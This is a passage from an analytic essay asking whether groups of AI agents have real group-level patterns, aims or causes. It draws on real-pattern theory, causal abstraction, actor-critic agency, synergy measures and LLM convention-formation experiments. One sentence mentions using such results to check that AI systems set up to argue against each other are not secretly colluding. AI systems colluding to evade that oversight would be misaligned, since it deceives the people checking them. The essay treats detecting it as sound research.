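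| From round 6, agents kept to A even when most recent partners had chosen B | 930 bits | 967 bits | group |
| Agents arrived at A by three different routes | 930 bits | 1,072 bits | group |

In the early-copying case, we assume the copying rule correctly predicts 80% of the choices in rounds 2 to 5. Each choice then takes 0.72 bits to encode instead of one. The individualist has found a pattern in choices that the supervisor saw only as irregular, just as Brown found one in what Jones treated as noise.

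When five agents account for all the exceptions, the individualist only has to name them, which takes about 26 bits. The supervisor's sentence is also misleading here because it implies that any agent might occasionally choose B, when 95 agents settled on A and five never did.

The copying rule can also do worse than the group rule. Suppose it predicts that an agent will copy the majority of its last three partners. Once 95% of choices are A, most of those partners will have chosen B in only about 11 of the 1,500 cases, and the two rules make different predictions only in these. If the agents chose A in ten of them, the copying rule has nine more exceptions than the group rule and needs about 37 more bits. The individualist could revise the rule to say that agents copy the most common choice on a shared board, but it is disputed whether a fact about the most common choice is an agent-level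 fact.

The group rule also has an advantage when agents reach the same choice by different routes. Suppose 50 agents copy their partners, 30 follow a note on the board, and 20 have an instruction in their prompts. If all of them choose A about 95% of the time, the group rule can leave out these differences. An account of how each agent decides needs three rules and a list of which rule each agent follows, which takes about 142 bits. The advantage shrinks if the investigator can read each agent's route from the log, because the list, like the pairings, then adds nothing to the length of the account.

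### When the two rules tie

In the case of mixed routes, the individualist can also leave out the routes and say that from round 6 each agent chooses A with a probability of 95%. This gives exactly the same code as the supervisor's rule, so both need 930 bits. We therefore can't determine by counting bits whether the rule is about a group or about each of its members.

New members might show whether the group-level rule predicts better than rules about individuals. Suppose ten agents join in round 21 and have had no partners yet. A rule about the original hundred agents doesn't apply to them, and the copying rule can't predict their first choices without past partners. The individualist can only guess, so recording those choices takes ten bits. The supervisor's rule implies that anyone who joins the group will use A. Under that rule, recording the choices takes less than one bit if all ten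 use A, but about 22 bits if five choose B. The individualist could extend the rule about the original agents to anyone who joins, but would then be using group membership to predict what an agent does.

If the two rules still tie after tests like this, the investigator has no reason to call either one indispensable for prediction, because the other does just as well. A tie doesn't make the supervisor's statement false. Dennett thinks two interpretations of a person can predict equally well overall, yet differ on something as serious as whether she will kill herself, with no further fact to settle which was right.

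Dennett also gives an example in which a local rule produces a large pattern. He started with blurred bars of dots, then repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at a random spot and changed every dot in it to the window's majority colour. This gradually sharpened the edges of the bars, much as agents that copy their partners can end up with a common format. He argues that even if we have good evidence about which process made a pattern, it can be rational to ignore that evidence and use the simplest description.

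Preferring the group rule, that 95% of agents use format A, is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which format to expect next week. An investigator who wants to know how the agents came to use A should prefer the copying rule, which describes individual agents. If a simulation of 100 copying agents reliably ends with nearly all of them using one format, the investigator can derive the group rule from the copying rule, but cannot tell from the 95% figure alone whether the agents copied.

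### Whether anything is untrackable without the group

Saving bits therefore doesn't establish that an explanation needs the group. Don Ross's condition for a real pattern, in *Rainforest Realism* (2000), comes closer to establishing it. Champagne (2013) quotes the condition in full in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*. Ross requires a real pattern to support predictions from some physically possible point of view and to encode the events more efficiently than the bit map. He also requires that some aspect of the events be impossible to track without the pattern.

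In the file-format example, the group pattern clearly fails the added condition if five agents account for all the exceptions, because a list of those agents gives more information than the group rule. It probably also fails if everyone copies their partners, because a simulation of the agents tracks how A spreads. The pattern is more likely to meet the condition when agents arrive at A by several routes and newcomers bring routes of their own. Their common feature is then that they use whatever the group uses. A reasoner with unlimited time could still work through the agents one by one, so the answer depends on whether "impossible" means impossible for that reasoner or for an actual investigator.

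Ladyman and Ross tightened the condition in 2007 so that a pattern is not real if a device could predict it by computing another, more economical real pattern. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this allows only one real pattern in each set of data, and that they give no reason for the limit. Their wording seems to allow more than one. In one of McAllister's own examples, the sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Nobody can predict the small difference from the large one, so both patterns could meet the condition.

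The tighter version rules out more group patterns than Dennett's does. Under it, if the copying rule is more economical and predicts that nearly all the agents will end up with one format, the group pattern is not real, even though it compresses the log. It seems enough for an investigator to call the group pattern redundant, since it still describes the choices correctly.

### Objections to the test

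Someone with a complete log might object to accepting any exceptions. Champagne develops this objection on behalf of Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. The objection is that the bit map is slow but leaves nothing out, while a description in terms of beliefs saves time by dropping information that nobody can recover from it. Champagne replies that all science does this. Astronomers, for example, use Newton's laws to compress the positions of the planets instead of storing every one. This reply seems right, but it doesn't favour descriptions of groups over descriptions of agents. "Each agent copies its partners" also leaves out detail, and an individualist can defend it in the same way.

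McAllister objects more generally that we can split data into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways, by picking any pattern, subtracting it from the data and calling the remainder noise. He argues that neither predictive success nor short description can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary, and if other causes add enough noise, a spurious pattern may give a shorter description than one with a genuine cause. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

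McAllister may be right about what is real, but an investigator can still rank the rules by how many bits they save on new data. "Agents with prime numbers choose A in odd rounds" is a pattern too, but if it is right only half the time, it saves none. Dennett makes a similar point about astrology, noting that people have become rich by selling its patterns but never by betting on them. But if McAllister is right, showing that the group-level pattern is real achieves very little, since every rival pattern is real too.

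The worry about too many patterns also has a mathematical answer. Cosma Shalizi points out in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* that Dennett considers a single sequence of data. For the random process that produced the sequence, there is a smallest model that predicts as well as any model could, and Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that it is essentially unique. An investigator could approximate this model with records of many runs, but a single log is only one sample of the process. The model would also consist of abstract states, and someone would still have to decide whether they describe the group or its members.

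Another objection is that the count depends on the language in which the rules are written. In ordinary text, at eight bits per character, the group rule "From round 6, 95% choose A." takes 216 bits, and the copying rule "Each agent copies what most of its last three partners chose." takes 488. The 272-bit difference exceeds the 110 bits that the copying rule saved in the early rounds, so the group rule would now give the shorter total. In a compact code designed for such rules, both might take a few dozen bits, and the copying rule would again give the shorter total.

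The choice of language matters less as the log grows, which partly answers the objection. A program of fixed length can translate between two general-purpose languages, so their shortest descriptions of the same data never differ by more than that length. In ten groups like this one, the copying rule would save about 1,100 bits on the early rounds, easily more than it takes to state the rule. With a short log, the investigator should try several reasonable languages and treat a small difference as a tie. Giving the whole result a name, such as "outcome 7", doesn't solve the problem. Dennett notes that a system with a name for every possible frame would, in the worst case, need names as long as the bit map.

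Someone also has to turn the log into data before the count can begin. This is easy in the example because the file name includes the format. But if the data were "the agent supported the plan" or "the agent opposed it", someone would first have to interpret thousands of messages. Tyler Millhouse proposes a test for this step in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex an interpretation has to be, the less likely the pattern is to be real. Millhouse measures complexity by the length of the program needed to carry out the interpretation.

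This is a serious criticism of the bit count, because an investigator can make any group look orderly by moving the complexity into the instructions for sorting messages. If those instructions run to forty pages and keep gaining exceptions for awkward cases, the neat pattern in the results may come from them. Investigators should therefore finalize the instructions before looking at the totals and include their length in the count. Individual-level rules have the same problem if they rely on the same sorted messages.

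### When a pattern supports talk of an attitude

Even if the group rule passes all these tests, it may only describe a regularity. The bar code pattern is real, but that doesn't mean its dots want to form bars. Dennett discusses treating a lectern as if it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that. Likewise, "the group wants to use A" adds nothing to "95% choose A" if it predicts only that most agents will choose A.

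A thermostat is a slightly better candidate. We can say it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, and we can predict what it does from these attitudes. But the same device could regulate the water level in a tank, so its states hardly need to be about heat. Dennett thinks the attribution becomes more specific as a system gets more ways to learn about its situation and to act on what it learns. On his view, to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably, and in many respects, by treating it as rational.

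By this standard, 1,500 choices of file format are poor evidence for an attitude. They are consistent with a group that prefers A, a group that wants to avoid conflicts between formats, and a group whose members repeat what they saw. Suppose the log also shows that the agents convert incoming files to A, ask outsiders to send A, and turn down a faster tool that only writes B. "The group wants everything in A" predicts all of this with one rule, while separate statistics would need a rule for each habit. If the agents also accept B from a customer who cannot produce A, but still store their own copy in A, the group rule has predicted something that none of the statistics covered. The individualist's best alternative is that each agent wants everything in A, and the investigator has to test that rule against the group rule by the same standard.

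## Testing a group-level model by intervening on the agents

"The group wants everything in A" and "each agent wants everything in A" can describe the same 2,000 file choices equally well, but they have different implications for choices that nobody made. The statement about each agent implies that if the supervisor had replaced half the agents with ones that prefer B, the replacements would have kept using B, whereas the statement about the group implies that they would soon have switched to A. No such replacement took place, so the log cannot be used to tell which statement is correct.

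Causal explanations generally imply what would have happened if the cause had been different. If the tester skipped the long tests because the planner wrote "Friday", then, other things being equal, the tester would have run them if the planner had written something else. An investigator normally checks this by changing the message and rerunning the agents. Since few reruns are exact, the investigator does this many times and measures how often the tester runs the long tests.

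### Two routes to one forecast

An investigator needs to know in advance which reruns would count against a group-level model. Causal abstraction provides a standard, by comparing a detailed model of the agents with a simpler model of the group. The investigator can change the agents, let them run, and then summarise what they did. Or the investigator can translate the change into the group's terms and work out its effect in the group model. The group model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both routes give the same result. In simplified notation, the condition that Jørgensen and colleagues use is

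P(summary of the agents' behaviour after change y) = P(group's behaviour after change ω(y))

where ω is the rule that translates changes to agents into changes to the group. Because the condition compares probabilities, the two sides must agree on how often each outcome occurs. It also has to hold when the investigator changes nothing, so a group model that gets the ordinary run wrong fails at once.

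For the five-agent software project, the group model might be that the team aims to release on a set date and does so. The table shows four changes the supervisor could make, with invented results for 50 reruns of each.

| Change to the agents | Translation | Forecast of the group model | Reruns that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the date from the tester's file | aim is still Friday | Friday | 47 of 50 |
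| Replace the coder with a copy that has no notes | aim is still Friday | Friday | 48 of 50 |
| Put Monday in every file and announce it | aim is now Monday | Monday | 46 of 50 |
| Put Monday in the release agent's calendar only | aim is still Friday | Friday | 2 of 50 |

The model works well until the supervisor changes the release agent's calendar, and then it fails. This suggests that the calendar determines the date, in which case the explanation should name the release agent.

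The supervisor could rescue the model by deciding, after seeing the reruns, that the calendar change gave the team a new aim. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition doesn't prevent this, because it places almost no restrictions on ω. They think any further restrictions must come from the particular case. Investigators should therefore write down their translations before they see the reruns, or the group model can never fail. They may leave a change untranslated, but the model then doesn't predict its effects.

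### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that one simple two-part system passes the test. In actor-critic learning, a common method for training AI systems, a critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and an actor tries to choose actions that get a high prediction. The pair behaves as if it were pursuing reward, even though neither part has the reward itself as its goal.

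In their one-step version, the actor chooses action 0 or 1, and the world then ends up in state 0 or 1. Let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward in the two states, and let sₐ be the chance that action a leads to state 1. The critic's most accurate prediction for action a is

(1 − sₐ)r₀ + sₐr₁

The actor chooses the action with the higher prediction. Each prediction equals the action's expected reward, so a single agent maximizing expected reward would make the same choice. For example, let r₀ = 0.2, r₁ = 0.9, s₀ = 0.3 and s₁ = 0.6. The predictions are 0.41 for action 0 and 0.62 for action 1, so the actor chooses 1. Swapping the reward probabilities r₀ and r₁ changes the predictions to 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to 0. The single-agent model predicts both choices without including a critic.

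It also helps identify incentives. A standard graphical test, applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world. The single agent does have one, because the state affects its reward. Checking only the parts could therefore miss this incentive.

But the proof covers changes to the rewards, the actions and their effects. It does not cover changes to the critic, which has no counterpart in the single-agent model. If an engineer damaged the critic so that it always favoured action 0, the actor would choose 0 even when 1 brought more reward. The engineer would need the two-part model to explain that choice.

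### Ruling out an empty kind of agency

Passing the test shows that a simpler causal model works, but that model might contain nothing that deserves to be called an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues count something as an agent with a certain goal if it always responds to its circumstances with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that serves the goal best. This definition is very easy to meet if any goal is allowed. Dennett's lectern meets it if we assign the lectern a constant utility, meaning that it values all outcomes equally, because whatever it does is then the best it could do. As they point out, we can't use this description to make useful predictions, although it leads to no false ones.

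They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. They also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The group model is a strong abstraction, which means that every change one could make in it corresponds to some change to the agents or their surroundings.
- The summary of the inputs to the group's decision loses no information.
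- Each member's policy stays the same whatever happens elsewhere.

The proof starts with any two sets of circumstances in the group model. By the first condition, each results from some change at the lower level. The members have the same policies in both, so they respond to any given input in the same way. Since the summary keeps different inputs distinct, the group must also respond to any given input in the same way, which means it has the same policy in both.

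The condition about the summary excludes cases where a change in the requests looks like a change in the group. For example, five scripts might accept all small requests and refuse all large ones, while the summary records each one only as "request". If customers start sending more large requests, the summary will show that the group accepts a smaller share of requests, even though no script has changed.

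It isn't clear how this result applies to language-model agents. If an agent's policy is the mapping from every possible text to its reply, the policy stays constant all week because the weights are fixed, so the third condition holds. But the second condition fails, because any readable summary of the agents' inputs loses a lot of information. If "policy" instead means something coarser, such as how the tester treats a deadline, a note from the planner can change it, so the result doesn't apply either. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results of this kind to check that AI systems set up to argue against each other aren't secretly cooperating, but those systems would first have to meet the conditions.

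Two agents that share a goal don't necessarily act as a single agent. In another of their examples, two agents each receive 2 points if both choose option 1, 1 point if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose option 1 for both. Two separate agents may get stuck at option 0, because either would lose its point by changing alone. A log in which both chose option 1 is consistent with either one agent or two, and the investigator can distinguish these possibilities only by starting the agents at option 0. Whether the pair counts as one agent here depends on how its members reason about each other. If each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose option 1 and the group model passes the test.

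### Five countries as agents

A group model will fit most groups only approximately, so it helps to measure how closely it fits. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total and between 99 and 412 in each. Each country's citizens vote on how much it pollutes. A citizen gains from some pollution at home but suffers harms that rise with the square of the country's own pollution and of the world total. The researchers then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might do, and calculated how much the countries would choose to pollute.

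The group model leaves out the citizens and treats each country as an agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and the researchers tested it on 500 new cases. The baseline always predicted the outcome that would have occurred if nobody's preferences had changed.

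| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the level that maximizes their total utility. The sum of utility functions of this form has the same form, so the country behaves exactly like an agent with that total as its utility. Since the group model is exact, the small remaining error must come from estimating the translation.

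Median voting does not guarantee this. The country adopts the middle vote, so it acts like one of its citizens, but a change in preferences can alter which citizen is in the middle. That is probably why the model with countries as agents does well without being exact.

Under the random dictator, one citizen in each country is chosen at random, and that citizen's preferences become the country's. The country still acts like an agent in any single draw, but its preferences may be different in the next. The network was given the changes in preferences but not the identity of the dictator, so it had no stable set of preferences to learn. The researchers even helped by supplying an average of citizens' parameters that the model had to estimate in the other cases. An investigator with a log could look up who had been selected and would do much better.

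These percentages are measured against a weak baseline that ignores every change the researchers made. The citizen-level model has no error because it generated the data. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, so the 95.0% is evidence that a group model can keep most of what matters, but not that anyone needs one here.

### Information that no single agent has

Even without a group model, an investigator can test whether the agents' behaviour has structure that no single agent's behaviour shows. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, does this by using information theory to measure synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and pays you if they match. Seeing one coin leaves your chance of being paid at one half, and you know the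 outcome only when you have seen both.

In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see one another's numbers, and don't know how many of them there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the sum swings back and forth past the target, so some have to adjust differently from others.

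Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. One had plain instructions, another gave each agent a persona with details such as an occupation and personality, and the last added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. One of the main measures was

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

V is the group's error, Xₖ is how far agent k's number is from an equal share of the target, and I(a; b) is how much information a gives about b. A positive S means that the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the total obtained by measuring each Xₖ separately and adding the results. If several Xₖ give the same information, the formula subtracts it more than once, so S can be negative even when there is synergy.

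About 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual significance test (p < 0.05), fewer than the about 5% expected by chance if there were no effect. When Riedl combined the results of all the groups, however, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. A corrected version of the measure was also above zero in all three conditions. The measure is therefore unlikely to be conclusive when applied to the log of a single group.

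The conditions differed more clearly on another measure, the information that three agents together give about the group's next error. It was around zero with plain instructions and with personas alone, but clearly positive when agents also had to think about the others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). In that condition, a third agent added almost no information to that from the most informative pair, so coordination was mostly between pairs of agents. Groups in the three conditions solved the task about equally often. Riedl found better performance where synergy came with redundancy, meaning that the agents' information also overlapped, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success.

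Riedl chose the prompts and repeated each condition many times, so the experiment is good evidence that instructions to individual agents can change how a group coordinates. The measures concern only prediction over time, and Riedl does not claim that they reveal causes. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition. The findings come from one task, although most of the other models tested gave similar results.

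Riedl doesn't support the holist claim that the group is more than its members, because S compares the group's error only with the members taken one at a time. The error is the sum of the ten numbers minus the target, so anyone with a complete log, which includes all ten, can calculate it.

### Conventions that single agents don't prefer

Experiments on how agents agree on a word raise the same issue, and they let an investigator trace the cause step by step. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked each to choose a letter. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its last five encounters and did not know it belonged to a population. With ten letters to choose from, populations of all four models tested came to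 agree on one letter, three of them within about 15 rounds.

Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. An agent built on Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which in 10,000 trials is not significantly different from an even split. It chose M 48.7% of the time in its second encounter, but 56.3% in its third. The agents usually repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, but they returned to M more readily than to Q. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M returned to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore turned up in more successful encounters, which led still more agents to choose it.

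Ashery and colleagues also intervened on populations that had already agreed on a letter, by adding committed agents that always used the other one. This tests whether a group has settled on a letter, because a settled group should withstand a small disturbance. The share of committed agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a population of 48, 2% is one agent, and it would be misleading to describe a population that one agent can convert as settled. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

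The number of agents matters too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used the same game with four models and 11 word pairs in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which PNAS published in August 2026. They found that interaction can strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already have, or create one where they have none. In one reversal, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

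In small groups, early luck can determine which word the group agrees on. Luck matters less as groups grow, and beyond a certain size every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. For one word pair and GPT-4o, the share of runs that ended on the favoured word rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the researchers enlarged the group. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Two of the researchers work at City St George's, a London university, which therefore advises testing a range of sizes in its statement on the study. The university also explains that "misalignment" in the title means a mismatch between what agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values.

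### Agents alone and agents interacting

Results like these show that nobody can predict the group's choice from agents tested alone. They do not prove that groups are irreducible, since Flint and colleagues derived the group's choice from agents interacting.

An agent in their game remembers at most five encounters, so with two words there are only 1,365 possible memories, including an empty one. The researchers took the model's probability of choosing each word for every one of these memories. They then simulated populations by looking up the probabilities, without running the model again, and the results agreed closely with those of real agents. For very large populations they used an equation:

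dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting one with memory j. The first term covers agents leaving memory k, and the sums cover agents entering it. By checking whether small departures from full agreement on a word die out or grow, the researchers explained which word wins in large populations and why large Llama populations sometimes never agree on certain pairs.

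This is close to Nagel's model of reduction. The table of probabilities is an agent-level theory, and the bridge principle is that a population has a convention once at least 98% of its recent encounters are matches. The derivation uses no information about the group except who meets whom and what the agents remember.

Researchers usually test a lone agent with an empty memory, which is only one row of the table. The asymmetry between Q and M was in other rows. Researchers can measure it in a single agent by giving it a made-up history, but they need to know which histories the interaction will produce. Tests of isolated agents can therefore miss a bias even when all its causes lie in how individual agents respond. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, reports a similar problem in conversations. Agents that began a discussion in agreement often drifted from their opening view, and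 tests on isolated models did not detect the bias.

The derivation also needs the rule by which the agents interact. In a different experiment, described in ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, agents had no memory or rewards but could see everyone's current choice. Large groups had more trouble agreeing, with an estimated limit of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Adding agents can therefore make agreement more certain or less likely, depending on what the agents see.

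An agent's responses may also change with the size of the group it sees. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes agents by how strongly the majority pulls them and by their own bias. It reports that in groups of 20 to 500, the pull stayed level or rose slightly with size, while the bias tended to shrink. Someone who measured both in a group of 20 would need to measure them again before forecasting for a group of 500.

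Agents that work for days have far too many possible contexts for anyone to write out the equivalent of the 1,365 rows. The derivation is therefore impractical in many cases, but that isn't evidence of any cause beyond the agents and their interactions.

### Needed or only safe to use

Even if a group model passes every test the investigator can think of, an individualist can still call it dispensable. Causal abstraction requires an agent-level model whose predictions match the group model's, so each success also shows that the investigator could have made the forecast with the agent-level model. On this view, passing shows that the investigator can safely leave out the agent-level details for the kinds of change tested, but not that those details were insufficient.

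Holists can object that each run of the agent-level model covers only the case someone specifies. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of asking how country A would react if country B adopted a certain policy. The question doesn't say which of B's citizens changed their minds. The citizen-level model can't run until someone specifies this, but the country-level model can. If the country-level model is a good abstraction, it also makes no difference to A's reaction which citizens changed their minds, as long as the changes translate to the same change at the country level. A single run of the citizen-level model isn't enough to establish this.

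The individualist can reply fairly well that A would react in the same way to any change in B's citizens that produced the policy. This reply refers to what country B does but not to its aims. A pollution level is a statistic about a country, and many individualists will accept statistics more readily than aims. To defend the aim as well, the holist has to show that it predicts how the country would respond in circumstances the statistic doesn't cover, such as a new tax or a change in another country.

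Reruns with different agents also directly test whether the group-level property meets List and Spiekermann's criterion for a cause, which is that it systematically makes a difference to the effect. If it does, someone who accepts the criterion has a reason to keep the group term even though the agent-level model predicts just as well. Someone who thinks a cause is whatever actually produced the event can accept the same results and still prefer an explanation that lists the agents.

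Jørgensen and colleagues also mention more practical reasons for a group model. The detailed model may take too much computation to run, or it may be a black box that nobody can use to simulate new interventions. An individualist would call these cases of Elster's second best. A group model is more useful to an investigator who can't rerun the agents, but it is also harder to trust, because the investigator can't test it in this way.

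If the agents can be rerun, the most useful tests are those where the group model and a simple agent-level rule predict different results. In the file-format example, the supervisor could pair one agent with three partners in a row that use B. If the agent switches to B, the rule that agents copy their partners has predicted its behavior better than the group model. If it stays with A, the individualist might suggest that it is following a note on the board, which the supervisor can test by deleting the note and rerunning the agents. The supervisor should also test an agent with no partners, no board and an empty memory. If that agent also chooses A 95% of the time, the group's preference may just be that of the underlying AI model.

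## Deciding whether derivability is enough for understanding

Suppose every group-level truth follows from the log. A reasoner with unlimited time could then deduce from the weights, the messages and a good bridge principle that the software team wanted to ship on Friday. Someone who checked each step would know that this is true, but might still be unable to say why the release went out on Friday, which is what the supervisor wants to know.

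### How long the record would take to read

Actual investigators are a long way from having unlimited time, as a rough estimate shows. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the July incident, many of them millions of tokens long, but its report gives no average length. Assume an average of 3 million tokens, 1.33 tokens to a word, and a reader who manages 250 words a minute:

1,300 × 3,000,000 = 3.9 billion tokens

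3.9 billion ÷ 1.33 ≈ 2.9 billion words

2.9 billion ÷ 250 ≈ 11.7 million minutes, or about 195,000 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need nearly 100 years to read everything once. Every input except the number of transcripts is an assumption. An average of 1 million tokens per transcript would cut the total to about 33 years. The figure could also be higher, because people read code and command output more slowly than prose.

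More readers would solve this problem. A hundred people could finish in about a year, and by METR's last visit OpenAI was letting its AI analysts process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to get through 3.9 billion tokens in about ten minutes. But someone who has read the whole record knows only what happened and in what order. For example, METR reports that a large share of two batches of agents stopped early on 12 July, even though the batches had different start times, and that it doesn't know why. The cause may lie outside the transcripts. Even if a complete log contained it, a reader would have to pick it out from everything else that happened around that time.

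### The ideal text and information about it

Railton (1981), in *Probability, explanation, and information*, calls a complete explanation an "ideal explanatory text". For an event with causes, this text would give a law-based account of every step leading to it, describe the mechanisms in full, and derive the laws from theory. It might be infinitely long, and nobody will ever write one. The explanations people actually give convey information about the ideal text. A statement is explanatory to the extent that it helps someone who doesn't know the text answer questions about it correctly. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" conveys one central feature of the text, and a physics textbook conveys far more.

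For the Friday release, the ideal text would cover every model call, how the weights turned each input into a reply, and what each tool did. The sentence "The team had settled on Friday" would give a small piece of information about that text. An individualist may want to conclude that the complete log is the ideal text and that the sentence about the team is a summary for people who don't have time to read it.

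But a complete log falls short of Railton's ideal text, because it contains the weights without any theory of how they work. Railton also extends the ideal text "to all levels of analysis" by including whatever reduces to, or supervenes on, the facts already in it. If the release happened partly because the team had settled on Friday, the ideal text includes a statement of that cause. Railton's account leaves open whether it was a cause, which depends on tests like the reruns with different agents.

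Railton also counts information about robustness as explanatory. His example is learning from a causal explanation of the First World War that a world war would have come about even if no bomb had exploded in Sarajevo. Likewise, it helps the supervisor to learn that the release would have gone out on Friday even without the planner's note. A history of the actual week, however detailed, doesn't include this. A reasoner with the weights could work it out, but only by also considering how the week would have gone without the note.

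On Railton's view, we understand an event to the extent that we could, in principle, produce any part of its ideal text. By that standard, someone who can derive everything about the release, and has the theory behind it, understands it fully. Railton admits that understanding deserves a fuller treatment than he gives it. The supervisor also needs to be able to tell which part of the text answers a given question, and Railton's standard leaves this out.

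### Deducing where the peg fits

Putnam's square peg, which fits a square hole but not a round one, illustrates this problem of relevance. Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* examines the 1973 version of the argument. Putnam grants that someone could deduce the peg's behaviour from a description of its elementary particles. He denies that the deduction would explain the behaviour, because an explanation must bring out the relevant features of a situation instead of burying them in irrelevant information.

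In the software project, the deduction from the weights corresponds to the one from the particles. The equivalent of the peg's shape might be that most agents had Friday in their files and that an agent with no date in its file copies the most common one. A supervisor who knows this can see why clearing the tester's file made no difference. The deduction contains the same fact, but nothing marks it as important among the billions of multiplications.

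Lugg objects that Putnam may have shown only that some explanations are not revealing. One could still hold that any deduction explains, whether or not it is revealing. Sober also thinks that the particles explain the fit, because they affect whether the peg fits. An account of them merely gives too much detail, whereas the peg's colour explains nothing because it has no effect on the fit.

Sober reports that Putnam doesn't mind whether we call the particle story a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all, but insists that its badness is not a matter of taste. Putnam argues that more general explanations are better because science looks for laws, and he quotes Alan Garfinkel's view that a good explanation still holds when we change the assumptions slightly. Sober replies that looking for laws can favour either level, because there are also laws about the small parts.

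If an account gives every detail equal prominence, its reader can't tell which details the release depended on. This is a defect even if we call the account an explanation, so Putnam's argument can be useful here without showing that the deduction from the weights explains nothing.

### Why this and not that

Garfinkel gives a way to decide which details matter. The blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* recounts his best-known example, which it calls apocryphal. In Garfinkel's version, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that this is where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than other places. According to *Explanation and determination* (2011), philosophers now commonly accept that most or all explanations involve such a contrast.

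"Why did the project release on Friday?" therefore contains several questions, and some of the answers don't mention the group.

| The question, with its contrast | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Why Friday rather than Monday? | The planner posted Friday first, and the others copied it |
| Why did the coder, rather than the tester, put off a large rewrite? | Only the coder had one to do |
| Why did all five work to one date rather than to five different dates? | Each agent with an empty date takes the most common one |
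| Why did the date stay the same rather than disappear when the supervisor cleared the tester's file? | The team had settled on Friday, so the remaining files and messages restored the date |

In an example from Garfinkel, a teacher announces that only one student will get an A, and Mary gets it. She got it rather than a classmate because she wrote the best paper. But the grading rule, not the quality of the papers, explains why there was one A rather than several, since several students might have written excellent papers. METR's puzzle about 12 July is similar, because describing the last step of each run would not explain why so many runs ended together.

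An individualist can point out that a teacher adopted the grading rule and that the copying rule is an instruction in each agent's prompt, so contrasts don't automatically favour the holist. But they do show what a deduction from the log lacks. The same deduction proves that the release was on Friday, that it was not on Monday, and that the five agents had one date, so it is equally relevant to every row of the table. To answer one of the questions, someone has to identify what would have been different if the alternative had happened.

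Sometimes the correct answer will disappoint the supervisor. If the planner's model gave Friday and Monday almost equal probabilities, the random seed decided between them. Railton holds that when an event happens by true chance, as in radioactive decay, nothing explains why one outcome occurred rather than another. Here the seed determines the draw, so a complete log does contain an answer, though that answer is only a number.

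### A chip with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether full access to every part of a system leads to understanding. The system was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulated copy to run video games. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience, treating three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

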